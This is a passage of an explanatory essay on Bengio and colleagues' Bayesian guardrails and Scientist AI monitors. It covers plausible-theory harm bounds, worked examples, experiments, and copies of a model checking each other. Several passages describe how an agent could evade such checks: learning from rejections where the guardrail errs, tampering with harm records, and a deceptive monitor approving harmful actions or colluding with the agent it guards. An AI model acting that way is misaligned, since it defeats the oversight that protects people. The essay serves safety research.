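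The guardrail checks every action because tests before release only sample a system's behaviour. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world produces the available data. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior as data arrive. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action in the current situation. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and designers can define it however they like, as long as every theory can assign it a probability.

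The obvious estimate is the average of those probabilities, weighted by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an imagined committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member's theory is right, but nobody knows whose. If only that member foresees harm, the average will be low and the committee may approve a harmful action. The highest estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the right one, so it is a safe upper limit. But when there are many theories, almost any action will have a high estimate of harm under some far-fetched one.

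Their main rule therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. It rejects the action if the chance of harm under any plausible theory is above the threshold. A smaller α admits more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

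Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to install a software patch on the main server, and the harm is an outage. Staff have already tried the patch on three test machines, one of which logged a warning. There are three theories, with invented numbers:

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a warning in each test | Posterior after three tests | Chance of an outage if installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
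| The patch is sound | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.01 |
| The patch struggles under heavy load | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.05 |
| The patch conflicts with the database | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is about 0.10, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 0.20 would allow the patch. If α is 0.009, the conflict theory is plausible because its posterior of 0.126 is above α, so the estimate is 0.60 and the guardrail rejects it.

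More testing can reverse this. If the next five tests produce no warnings, the posterior of the conflict theory falls to 0.0094, which is just enough to keep it plausible. After a sixth clean test, it falls to 0.0054 and the theory is no longer plausible. The highest remaining estimate is then 0.05, so the guardrail allows the installation.

### Why the bounds hold

The value of α in the example comes from the main theorem. Choose a small probability δ of the guarantee failing, and set α below δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

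P(H | action, data, true theory) ≤ the highest P(H | action, data, theory) among plausible theories,

for every possible action at every moment. In the example, the smallest prior is 0.10. For a 90% guarantee δ is 0.1, so any α below 0.01 works, whichever of the three theories is true.

The theorem holds because data that come from the true theory rarely lower its posterior by much. Suppose the conflict theory is true and has a prior of 0.10, with a reciprocal of 10. The first test is then equally likely to produce a warning or a clean result. A warning would raise the theory's posterior to 0.294, with a reciprocal of 3.4, while a clean result would lower it to 0.060, with a reciprocal of 16.6. The average of these two reciprocals is 10, the same as the reciprocal of the prior.

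The same calculation applies at every later step, so the reciprocal never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The posterior of the conflict theory therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.01, a tenth of its prior. If it stays above that, the theory stays plausible, and the highest estimate among plausible theories can't be lower than the true one.

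The proof doesn't require independent observations. In the general case, a theory gives probabilities for whole sequences of data, so each observation can depend on everything before it. This matters for agents, whose actions affect what they observe later. The theorem requires a countable list of theories, meaning one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list must include the true theory with a prior above zero, and the guardrail must calculate the posterior exactly.

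If each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, a simpler rule works eventually. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior, provided that no two theories describe the same distribution. Let its posterior be w and its harm probability h, and let w′ and h′ be the same quantities for the selected theory. Then

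w × h′ ≥ w′ × h′ ≥ w × h.

The first inequality holds because w is the highest posterior, and the second because the selected theory has the largest product. Dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h, so the estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the hospital example, this rule would reject the patch at first but allow it after three more clean tests instead of six. If the patch conflicts with the database, there is a one in eight chance of three clean tests in a row, and the guardrail would then approve a patch with a 60% risk of causing an outage.

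The general theorem avoids that problem, but its guarantee depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. A theory detailed enough to describe the world correctly might have a tiny prior. If that prior were one in a billion, a 90% guarantee would need α below one in ten billion, so a theory with a posterior of one in ten billion could block an action by itself.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

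Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a separate theory, and all the theories start out equally probable.

The agent chooses partly at random but favours arms that it expects to give high rewards. If a reward is above a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 pulls. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

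The experiment compared the two rules above with a guardrail that averages over the posterior and with one that was given the true theory. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at each of several thresholds. With a very small α, the most-cautious-theory rule rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few pulls and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the most-cautious-theory rule with a small α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

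This is weak evidence for preferring the most cautious theory to the average. However, the experiment suits averaging unusually well. The simulation picks the hidden list from the guardrail's own prior, and with only 1,024 theories the guardrail can calculate the posterior exactly. Averaging is riskier when the prior is badly wrong, and the experiment doesn't test that.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 25 pulls has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

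The researchers also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem guarantees very little at those values. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee needs α below about 0.0001, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. The good overall record also came mostly from fairly safe arms. The arms that a guardrail most needs to catch are those with a true 50% chance of an explosion, and for these the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

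### When the guardrail's verdicts have effects

The harm estimate depends on the situation, the proposed action and the past data, but not on the guardrail's own verdict. This is reasonable when the guardrail judges another system's action. For example, a software patch that conflicts with a database will do so whatever the guardrail estimates. The guardrail can predict the action's effects without assuming anything about the effects of its own answers, so it avoids the contradiction of estimating the harm of answers it treats as having no effects.

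This design also ignores any harm from rejecting an action. It estimates the total chance of harm if the action goes ahead, without subtracting the chance of harm if the action is rejected. The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Rejecting every arm in the slot-machine experiment only ends the episode, but if a hospital rejects a software patch, hackers may exploit the flaw that the patch would have fixed.

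If the guardrail learns only from the results of actions it approves, its verdicts determine which data it receives. Those data then determine which actions it approves later, so the observations are not independent and the simpler theorem doesn't apply. The general theorem can still apply, because each theory in the design also describes the agent's behaviour. The proof still holds if the true theory is on the list and correctly describes how verdicts filter the data.

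The guarantee can still hold after this filtering even if the guardrail becomes useless. Suppose the hospital has no test machines, and the only way to learn about the patch is to install it on the main server. The conflict theory starts at its prior of 0.10, which is high enough to make it plausible, so the guardrail rejects the installation and nobody collects the evidence that could lower that probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a similar trap for Bayesian agents. If a wrong action can do permanent damage, such an agent avoids actions that seem dangerous, and so may never gather enough evidence to correct a bad prior.

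An agent can also change its proposals in response to a rejection. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guardrail briefly explains each rejection and the agent proposes a revised action, with up to three proposals at each step. The general theorem covers this case because its inequality holds for all actions at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

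Guarantees about averages can fail more easily. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phone apps, sets its threshold using past actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It can ensure that, on average, no more than 1% of the actions an agent carries out are harmful. This requires new actions to resemble the labelled ones statistically, though it doesn't require a true theory. An agent that revises its proposals until one passes may break that resemblance. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a similar method for agents that use software tools, warns that its limit applies to the approved actions as a whole. A subset of them could contain a much higher share of harmful actions.

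People also respond to a guardrail's verdicts, and the guardrail can account for this if at least one of its plausible theories does. Suppose hospital staff normally watch the server after an installation, which keeps the chance of an outage at 0.05, but stop watching when a guardrail has approved the patch, which raises the chance to 0.30. If every theory on the list assumes that staff always keep watching, the highest estimate is 0.05 and the guardrail approves the patch. The guarantee doesn't apply in this case, because the true theory is missing from the list. If at least one plausible theory includes the staff's reaction, the highest estimate is 0.30, which is above the threshold of 0.20, so the guardrail rejects the patch.

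Showing the staff the estimate would make the forecast self-defeating again. If they watch the server only when the estimate is above 0.20, then an estimate of 0.05 leads to a true risk of 0.30, and an estimate of 0.30 leads to a true risk of 0.05. A plain approval or rejection avoids this, because the guardrail only has to estimate the chance of harm given approval.

If the agent or the staff anticipate verdicts, however, the true theory has to describe the guardrail's own calculations, which cover every theory on the list, including the true one. Game theorists call a similar circularity the grain of truth problem. They ask whether a player's list of possible opponents can include opponents who reason the way the player does.

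Small changes to the list can make this fail. Leike and colleagues consider two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round or the first betrayal, and then stop for good. The best response to those beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's list includes what the other will actually do. But if the list also includes copying the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

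Leike and colleagues found a much larger list that works, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended the result. Their lists include every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best responses. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. A computer can approximate such a device as closely as desired, but with no way to determine how close it has come. Neither paper discusses guardrails, but the results suggest that a list of theories can include its own user without contradiction, though perhaps not in a form anyone could run.

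The data can also become unreliable, because an agent whose actions keep failing the harm check might benefit from tampering with the records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the true theory with a rival that predicts what the records will show instead of what actually happens. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α both very probably remain plausible. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the rival theory, and the true theory might no longer be among the plausible ones.

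### Whether the true theory is on the list

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* states the assumption that the true theory is on the list, but offers no way to check it. This is the main objection in an unsigned post on the forum LessWrong, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*. Checking the assumption would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the guarantee. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written by language models, so the post doesn't count as expert opinion. The objection is still correct, and can be confirmed from the theorem's proof alone.

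The post's claim that there is no fallback if the true theory is missing is slightly too strong. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness means predicting the observed data well, and a theory can do that while being badly wrong about a rare disaster. If several theories are equally close, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior repeatedly swings from near certainty in one theory to near certainty in the other.

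A longer list of theories is more likely to include the truth, but it usually leaves each theory with a smaller prior. The same guarantee then needs a smaller α, which allows less plausible theories to block actions. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim safety only relative to the posterior, and leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

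Overcaution is the first open problem listed in the 2025 paper. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can exceed the truth. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

The calculations are also intractable for realistic theories. Even storing a full theory of the world might be impossible, so the researchers would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the ways a person imagines a risky decision could go wrong. They propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and using another learned method to search for the most cautious plausible theory. Bengio hopes this would make guardrails safer as computing power grows, because the estimates would get closer to the true posterior even without more data. The guardrail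 would also need a way to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

A learned estimate will contain errors, and the theorem's protection against repeated proposals doesn't cover them. Suppose a neural guardrail wrongly approves 1% of dangerous actions, and its errors are independent. An agent then has about a 3% chance of getting at least one dangerous action approved if it proposes three, and about a 63% chance if it proposes 100. An agent that has learned where the errors are could need only one attempt, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing this among their unsolved problems.

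## The 2025 Scientist AI plan, in which one copy checks another

A guardrail can also judge a predictor's answers. In their February 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose that one copy of the system answer a question as though its answer would have no effect, while a second copy estimates what would happen if people read that answer.

### What each copy does

The plan aims for a predictor with no goals of its own, but people could still misuse it. A user might ask for help with a bioweapon, or with propaganda tailored to particular voters. They could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, then carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose using another copy of the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate whether a question or an answer poses an unacceptable risk.

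The first copy can receive an inert-answer query, such as how likely an event is if somebody deletes the output immediately. The second copy then assesses whether showing the answer to people could cause harm or breach ethical constraints. It doesn't alter the prediction, because the system would then be choosing numbers for their effects again. Withholding an answer is also a choice made for its effects, but the system can only withhold the answer or release it unchanged.

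Rules against harm are often vague, so the checking copy estimates the probability that an answer violates at least one plausible interpretation of a rule. Suppose the rule is that the system must not influence elections, and a newspaper asks for a forecast of the result. On a narrow reading, the rule bans only false statements about candidates, and the chance of a violation is 1%. On a broad reading, it bans anything that changes turnout, and the chance is 80%. If the narrow reading has a weight of 70%, the weighted average is about 25%, and a guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 30% would release the forecast. But the chance of violating at least one reading is at least 80%, so the 2025 plan would withhold it.

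In their 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a similar check for a public version of the system. Users could ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, because asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position might produce a drug recipe. Another instance of the system would filter out such queries, along with any others likely to cause significant harm. But the filter has to predict what people would do with an answer, which is a question about agents, so the ban can apply to users but not to the scaffold.

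The harm of answering a query can depend on the answer. If a user asks whether a weapon recipe works, an answer of 0.9 encourages an attack, while 0.01 might discourage one. A filter that checks only the query has to average over the answers the system might give. Checking the answer can be more precise, but the filter's refusals may then reveal something about it.

### Why the copies don't contradict each other

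For the weaker bank, the first copy gets the inert-answer query, and the second gets the intervention queries about publishing the forecast or publishing nothing. Neither copy has to assume both that the forecast has effects and that it has none.

The check doesn't strictly require two copies, because the system in the 2025 plan keeps no memory between queries and gives the same result for identical queries. A second copy is another run of the same network, so a later design can use one model for both roles and separate them by type of query.

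A separate run needn't see the conversation that produced the answer, so a user who misled the first run would have to mislead the second one too. But a fresh start may not improve checking much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the model that wrote the material got 27.1% when it reviewed it in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

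The checking copy also needs to know where the forecast comes from, which the answering copy can do without. Bengio and colleagues suggest not mentioning the AI in the answering copy's query, to make it harder for any hidden agent to work out its own situation. If the checking copy's query likewise described the forecast only as a number that somebody reads, the checker might wrongly treat it as harmless, since the depositors panic because they trust the forecaster.

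### Premises that are almost impossible

Bengio and colleagues want every query to have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent could choose among them based on their effects. This problem arises when a query's premise has zero probability. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), so if P(B) is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the training objective.

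Inert-answer queries can run into this. Suppose somebody deletes one forecast in a thousand before anyone reads it, and a bank run follows 4% of those deletions. The ratio is then 0.00004/0.001 = 0.04. If the data established that nobody ever deletes a forecast, the ratio would be 0/0. If the probability of deletion were one in a billion, an error of one in ten billion in the numerator could change the result from 0.04 to 0.14.

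The proposed guardrail can reject queries whose premise is impossible or less probable than a small threshold, especially if harm could result. A strict version of this rule would also reject many queries that assume the answer will have no effects. For example, if depositors follow a forecaster closely, the premise that nobody will read the next forecast is extremely improbable. The scaffold would need to exempt such queries or handle their premises differently from ordinary evidence.

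Bengio and colleagues also present the second copy as a way to manage the risk from inconsistent premises. The second copy can block an arbitrary answer that looks harmful to release, but it can't give the first copy's query a definite answer.

### How capable the checker has to be

The 2025 plan requires the checker to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. A copy of that AI meets this requirement automatically.

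A weaker checker may miss errors in a stronger model's answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions to hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in responses from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models identified errors more easily in Claude's responses.

Even a checker as capable as the model it checks may not be enough, because predicting harm can be harder than answering. Judging whether a weapon recipe works takes knowledge of chemistry, while predicting an attack also takes knowledge of the people who might use the recipe. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where it is often easier to check a solution than to find one. For factual questions, checking took essentially the same knowledge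 as answering. Forecasting harm seems closer to answering factual questions.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing power than the system it guards because it specialises in predicting harm. This could well be true for familiar dangers. For example, a small checker might recognise a known nerve agent. But to judge a new molecule, it would need to understand the chemistry about as well as the system that proposed it.

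Capability matters most when something is searching for the checker's mistakes. In the interview, Bengio describes an agent that learns from past rejections which proposals will get through. A predictor that gains nothing when its answers are released has no reason to search for such mistakes, though its users might.

### Errors that copies share

A copy is as capable as the original but not independent of it. Suppose factory managers ask a Scientist AI about 1,000 dangerous chemical procedures, and the answering copy wrongly rates 100 of them as safe. For each of these 100, the checking copy estimates what would happen if the managers received the answer. If it also rates the procedure as safe, it predicts no injuries and lets the answer through.

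Assume that 70 of the 100 mistakes come from a gap in what the network learned, such as a reaction that its data doesn't cover. Every copy makes these 70 mistakes. The other 30 are slips, which each copy makes independently among the remaining 930 procedures. The table compares the checking copy with other possible checkers, using invented numbers.

| Checker | Procedures it would wrongly pass on its own | Procedures that both systems wrongly pass |
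|---|---|---|
| Equally capable, with fully independent errors | 100 | 10 |
| Copy | 100 | 71 |
| Separately trained, equally capable | 100 | 23 |
| Separately trained, weaker | 250 | 37 |

The copy catches nearly all the slips but none of the mistakes from the gap. Adding a third copy would reduce the total only from 71 to 70. The separately trained checkers do better because they wrongly pass fewer of the procedures in the gap. The equally capable one wrongly passes 20, and the weaker one 30. So a checker that makes two and a half times as many mistakes as a copy can still be more useful, if its mistakes are different enough.

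Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated, so that nine of the measures add nothing.

A checking copy is better suited to catching harmful answers that are correct, as in deliberate misuse, than to catching harmful mistakes. If a user asks about a weapon recipe that works, the answer is dangerous because it is correct, and the checking copy can use the same knowledge of chemistry to recognize the danger.

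Bengio and colleagues describe how training could miss good theories. They compare the search to that of a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can't be sure of having found them all without checking every spot. Both copies will lack any theory that training misses. The researchers would give the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate, which should help with known reactions but not with undiscovered ones. They would also lower the acceptable level of estimated harm when the estimate is uncertain, but this helps only if the network can tell that its estimate is unreliable.

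Experiments suggest that models often repeat their own errors when checking their answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the model had produced it. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

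Hiding the original answer did not solve the problem, because models that tried again without seeing their wrong answers gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Medical images are an unusually hard case, and the checkers accepted wrong answers much less often on general images. The checkers judged whether answers were correct, not whether releasing them would do harm, so the results are more relevant to the factory example than to the weapon recipe.

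A more specific question helped even with the same model. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh run then described that detail without seeing either answer, and the description determined the verdict. Wrong answers were accepted 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that only hid the answer. Similarly, a scaffold could ask whether two chemicals produce a toxic gas instead of whether an answer is harmful.

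Checkers can also use information that the network lacks. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a checking system for long tasks. It attributes part of the benefit of same-model checking to looking up evidence for particular claims, and part to human-written checks for requirements that every attempt missed. Either method could reveal a dangerous reaction that no copy had learned about.

### Whether a verdict needs its own check

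The checker's verdict is also an answer, and it can have effects. If it needed its own check, that check would need one too, and so on forever. Adding more copies wouldn't help much anyway, as the third copy in the factory example shows.

The original check can cover most of the harm estimate's effects. The estimate goes to the scaffold, and no person needs to read it, so the assumption that an answer has no effects is nearly true here, unlike in the case of the bank forecast. The estimate affects the world only through the scaffold's decision to release or withhold the answer, and the checker has already been asked about both options.

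The question about release must describe everything that people will see. If the system adds a note saying that the answer passed a safety check, the question should include that note, because people who read it may become less careful, like the hospital staff who stopped watching the server.

Limiting the verdict to one bit, release or withhold, prevents people from reacting to the estimate itself. But twenty such verdicts can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a user who submits many versions of a request might find out where the threshold is. The scaffold may also need to limit repeated attempts.

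If the checker breaks down or its estimate is too uncertain, the scaffold can end the chain of checks by sending a fixed refusal that people approved beforehand, so no other model has to judge it. The designers still have to decide when a refusal isn't a safe default, as with the flood warning.

Bengio and colleagues would also let the guardrail refer difficult cases to humans. This ends the chain too, but a person then has to read an answer that no check has approved. A reviewer might be misled by persuasive text or learn how to build a weapon.

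These measures don't help if the checker wrongly approves a harmful answer. People eventually have to trust some component because of how they trained it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this for their estimator, the part of the system that supplies probabilities. They allow another part, the generator, to produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally, and the estimator's neutrality is supposed to come from its training.

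### A copy or a separately trained checker

The evidence mostly favours a separately trained checker for catching mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. A checker accepted wrong answers more often the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking.

In Song's comparison, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model, which suggests that the factory example may be too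 optimistic about its weaker checker.

Separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies built them.

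Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The method inflates this figure because it defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

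In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agrees that training a separate checker of equal capability would also roughly double the computing cost. In Bengio's view, a shared network also lets developers train the part that proposes actions together with the guardrail, so they can discourage that part from exploiting cases where the guardrail is uncertain. They can't do this if someone else builds the agent.

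The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises a further objection to using copies as monitors. He understands that Anthropic uses its Mythos model to monitor itself, and asks why a company would trust a model to do this if it doesn't trust the model in the first place. Bengio agrees, and worries that a deceptive monitor could approve harmful actions to serve hidden goals. The objection is weaker when the answering copy is honest and the danger comes from what users do with its answers. But if training has accidentally produced a Scientist AI with hidden goals, its copies may share them. Dung and Mai leave open whether a Scientist AI could collude with an agent it was guarding, though they think removing its agency would probably prevent this.

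Even a separately trained checker would be little help to the factory managers if it and the answering model had learned from the same incomplete chemistry data. To catch mistakes caused by gaps in that data, the checker would need information that the answering model lacked, such as accident reports or new laboratory tests.

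## The 2026 Scientist AI Predictor, which treats a released answer as an intervention

In the 2025 plan, one copy of the system answers as though nobody will act on its answer. Bengio and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2026 paper, where the predictor's model of the world includes every answer the system might release and the effects of those answers. They keep a narrower version of the old idea, in which the predictor may forecast the effects of its answers but those effects may not be used to train it.

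### Released answers as facts about the world

The predictor assigns probabilities to statements, such as "there is a run on the bank on Monday". The model can include an answer's effects only if its statements can describe the answer. This is awkward because every statement about an answer raises new questions, and the system could release answers to those too.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by building the language in stages. The first stage contains ordinary statements. The second adds statements about the answers to first-stage questions, such as "the system releases 0.60 as the chance of a run". The third adds statements about the answers to questions that mention those answers, such as "how likely is the bank to need a rescue if the system releases 0.60?" The full language combines all the stages. Strictly, each released answer is a binary number of fixed length, and each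 digit has its own true-or-false statement. An extra digit records whether the system withheld the answer.

In a causal model built from these statements, arrows can lead from the released forecast to the depositors, and from the depositors to the run. The proof that a harm check always returns zero assumes that no arrows leave the answer, so it doesn't apply here. The models must not contain a path from a released answer back to the predictor's own training data, which already exist when the system releases its first answer.

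The predictor must answer intervention queries, such as how likely a bank run is if the system releases a forecast of 0.60. The prior and the data determine one correct probability for each query, even if depositors react strongly to the forecast.

### Why the system's own answer is not evidence

Setting an answer with do() is allowed to change only the predictor's beliefs about later events. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the error that this rule prevents.

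In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model has no access to this knowledge, so it correctly predicts a 50% chance that the expert will open each box. Suppose the model then picks box 1 itself but treats the choice as though the expert had made it. It becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have become certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The right estimate is still 50%, because the model's choice didn't depend on where the prize was.

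Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an imperfect expert on a slot machine with five arms. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a worse arm. It came to favour the best arm in all three runs when it treated those choices as interventions.

A guardrail that made this error could approve a deadly answer. Suppose that one dam in ten is weak and about to fail, and engineers have only ever given the all-clear for sound dams, so nobody in the records has died after an all-clear. A predictor that treated its own all-clear as evidence would infer that the dam was sound and estimate no risk from releasing the all-clear. But if the system has no information about this particular dam, the chance that it will fail is still 10%, and people who trusted the all-clear would be living below it.

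Conditioning and intervening give the same result if the model has everything the expert saw, because the expert's choice then provides no new information. Heitzig adds that this is also true if hypothetical answers come from outside and the predictor doesn't model the process that produces them.

Where the distinction does matter, applying it requires causal knowledge as well as data. If opening a box put the prize inside, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice. In the 2026 design, the order of events supplies some of this knowledge, since released answers come after the training data. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include clauses with do(), and they only sketch how to add them.

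### Forecasts that are still right after release

A system that can answer intervention queries can check whether a forecast is self-consistent before releasing it. A forecast q is self-consistent if q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)), where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the event and x is the background given in the question. For the original bank, the estimate is 0.02 if the released forecast is at most 0.10 and 0.60 if it is higher, so only 0.02 and 0.60 are self-consistent.

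Whether any solution exists depends on how people react. Heitzig recounts that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, responded to claims that correct public predictions were impossible by showing that they can exist. For a single probability, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so if the true chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

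This argument fails for the attentive fuel company because its response jumps when the forecast reaches 10%. If the chance of a shortage instead started at 20%, and each percentage point in the forecast brought enough tankers to cut that chance by one point, a forecast of 10% would be correct.

If the equation has no solution, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release a forecast that comes as close as possible to satisfying it. For the original fuel company, that forecast is 10%. Releasing it makes the true chance 2%, so the forecast is eight points too high and five times the true chance. Any lower forecast would be off by more than ten points.

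The predictor doesn't have to solve the equation, and the choice between 0.02 and 0.60 falls to the scaffold.

### What training may use

Inert-answer queries kept the predictor from choosing a forecast because of what that forecast would cause. Without them, developers have to provide that protection through training. Bengio and colleagues prohibit rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects actually happen, are wanted by somebody or are only predicted by the system.

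In the bank example, training is allowed to penalise the predictor for estimating a 0.30 chance of a run after a forecast of 0.60, if the posterior gives 0.60. It must not penalise the predictor because its forecast caused a run, or favour a version whose forecasts came true. Training can also include simulated depositors who react to a forecast, but it must not adjust the predictor by feeding the results back through that forecast.

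Consequences can still become data later if developers record what followed a release and train a new predictor on a larger dataset that includes the record. The new predictor then has to explain that record like any other observation.

LawZero's overview puts the same idea into the wording of the questions. In training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask only how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for different values of q, while acknowledging that the system might answer something else. The question fixes the answer, so the predictor can't improve its score by choosing a different one. The technical paper is less restrictive because it requires the predictor to handle such questions but also trains it to explain ordinary data.

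Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to enforce the ban, which is to split the training objective J into two parts:

J = J_past(explanations; data) + J_future(forecasts; explanations held fixed).

The first part fits the predictor's explanations to the data. For example, it could use old bank runs to fit an explanation of how depositors react to bad news. The second part makes the forecasts agree with those explanations. A stop-gradient, a common device in machine learning, makes training treat the explanations as constants here. If the forecast for do(answer = 0.60) doesn't match the explanation of how depositors react, the second part should correct the forecast rather than change the explanation to make depositors seem calmer.

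This only works if the past is a good guide to the future. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require every future variable to follow the same causal rule as some past one. The stop-gradient blocks only one of the ways that correcting a forecast can change the explanations. If the same network weights produce both, the correction changes those weights and can still shift the explanations. Developers might need separate networks, or some other way to protect what the explanation part has learned.

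### A definition based on symmetry

Banning certain signals does not rule out that training favours some outcomes in a less obvious way. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a formal definition that compares equally likely futures.

Suppose two towns are competing for a factory, and nothing known so far favours either. Swapping the towns in every possible future leaves the past unchanged and exchanges each future for an equally likely one. Training that rewards only accuracy should work the same way after the swap, but training that rewards a predictor for bringing the factory to the first town would not, because the swap turns a success into a failure.

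In general, let σ be a reversible relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Write σy for the relabelled version of a statement y. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

An objective is consequence-invariant if it always gives a predictor and its relabelled version the same score. A training process is consequence-invariant if the probability of moving from one predictor to another stays the same when σ relabels both.

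The posterior satisfies the definition. Let P₀ be the prior and D the data.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D).
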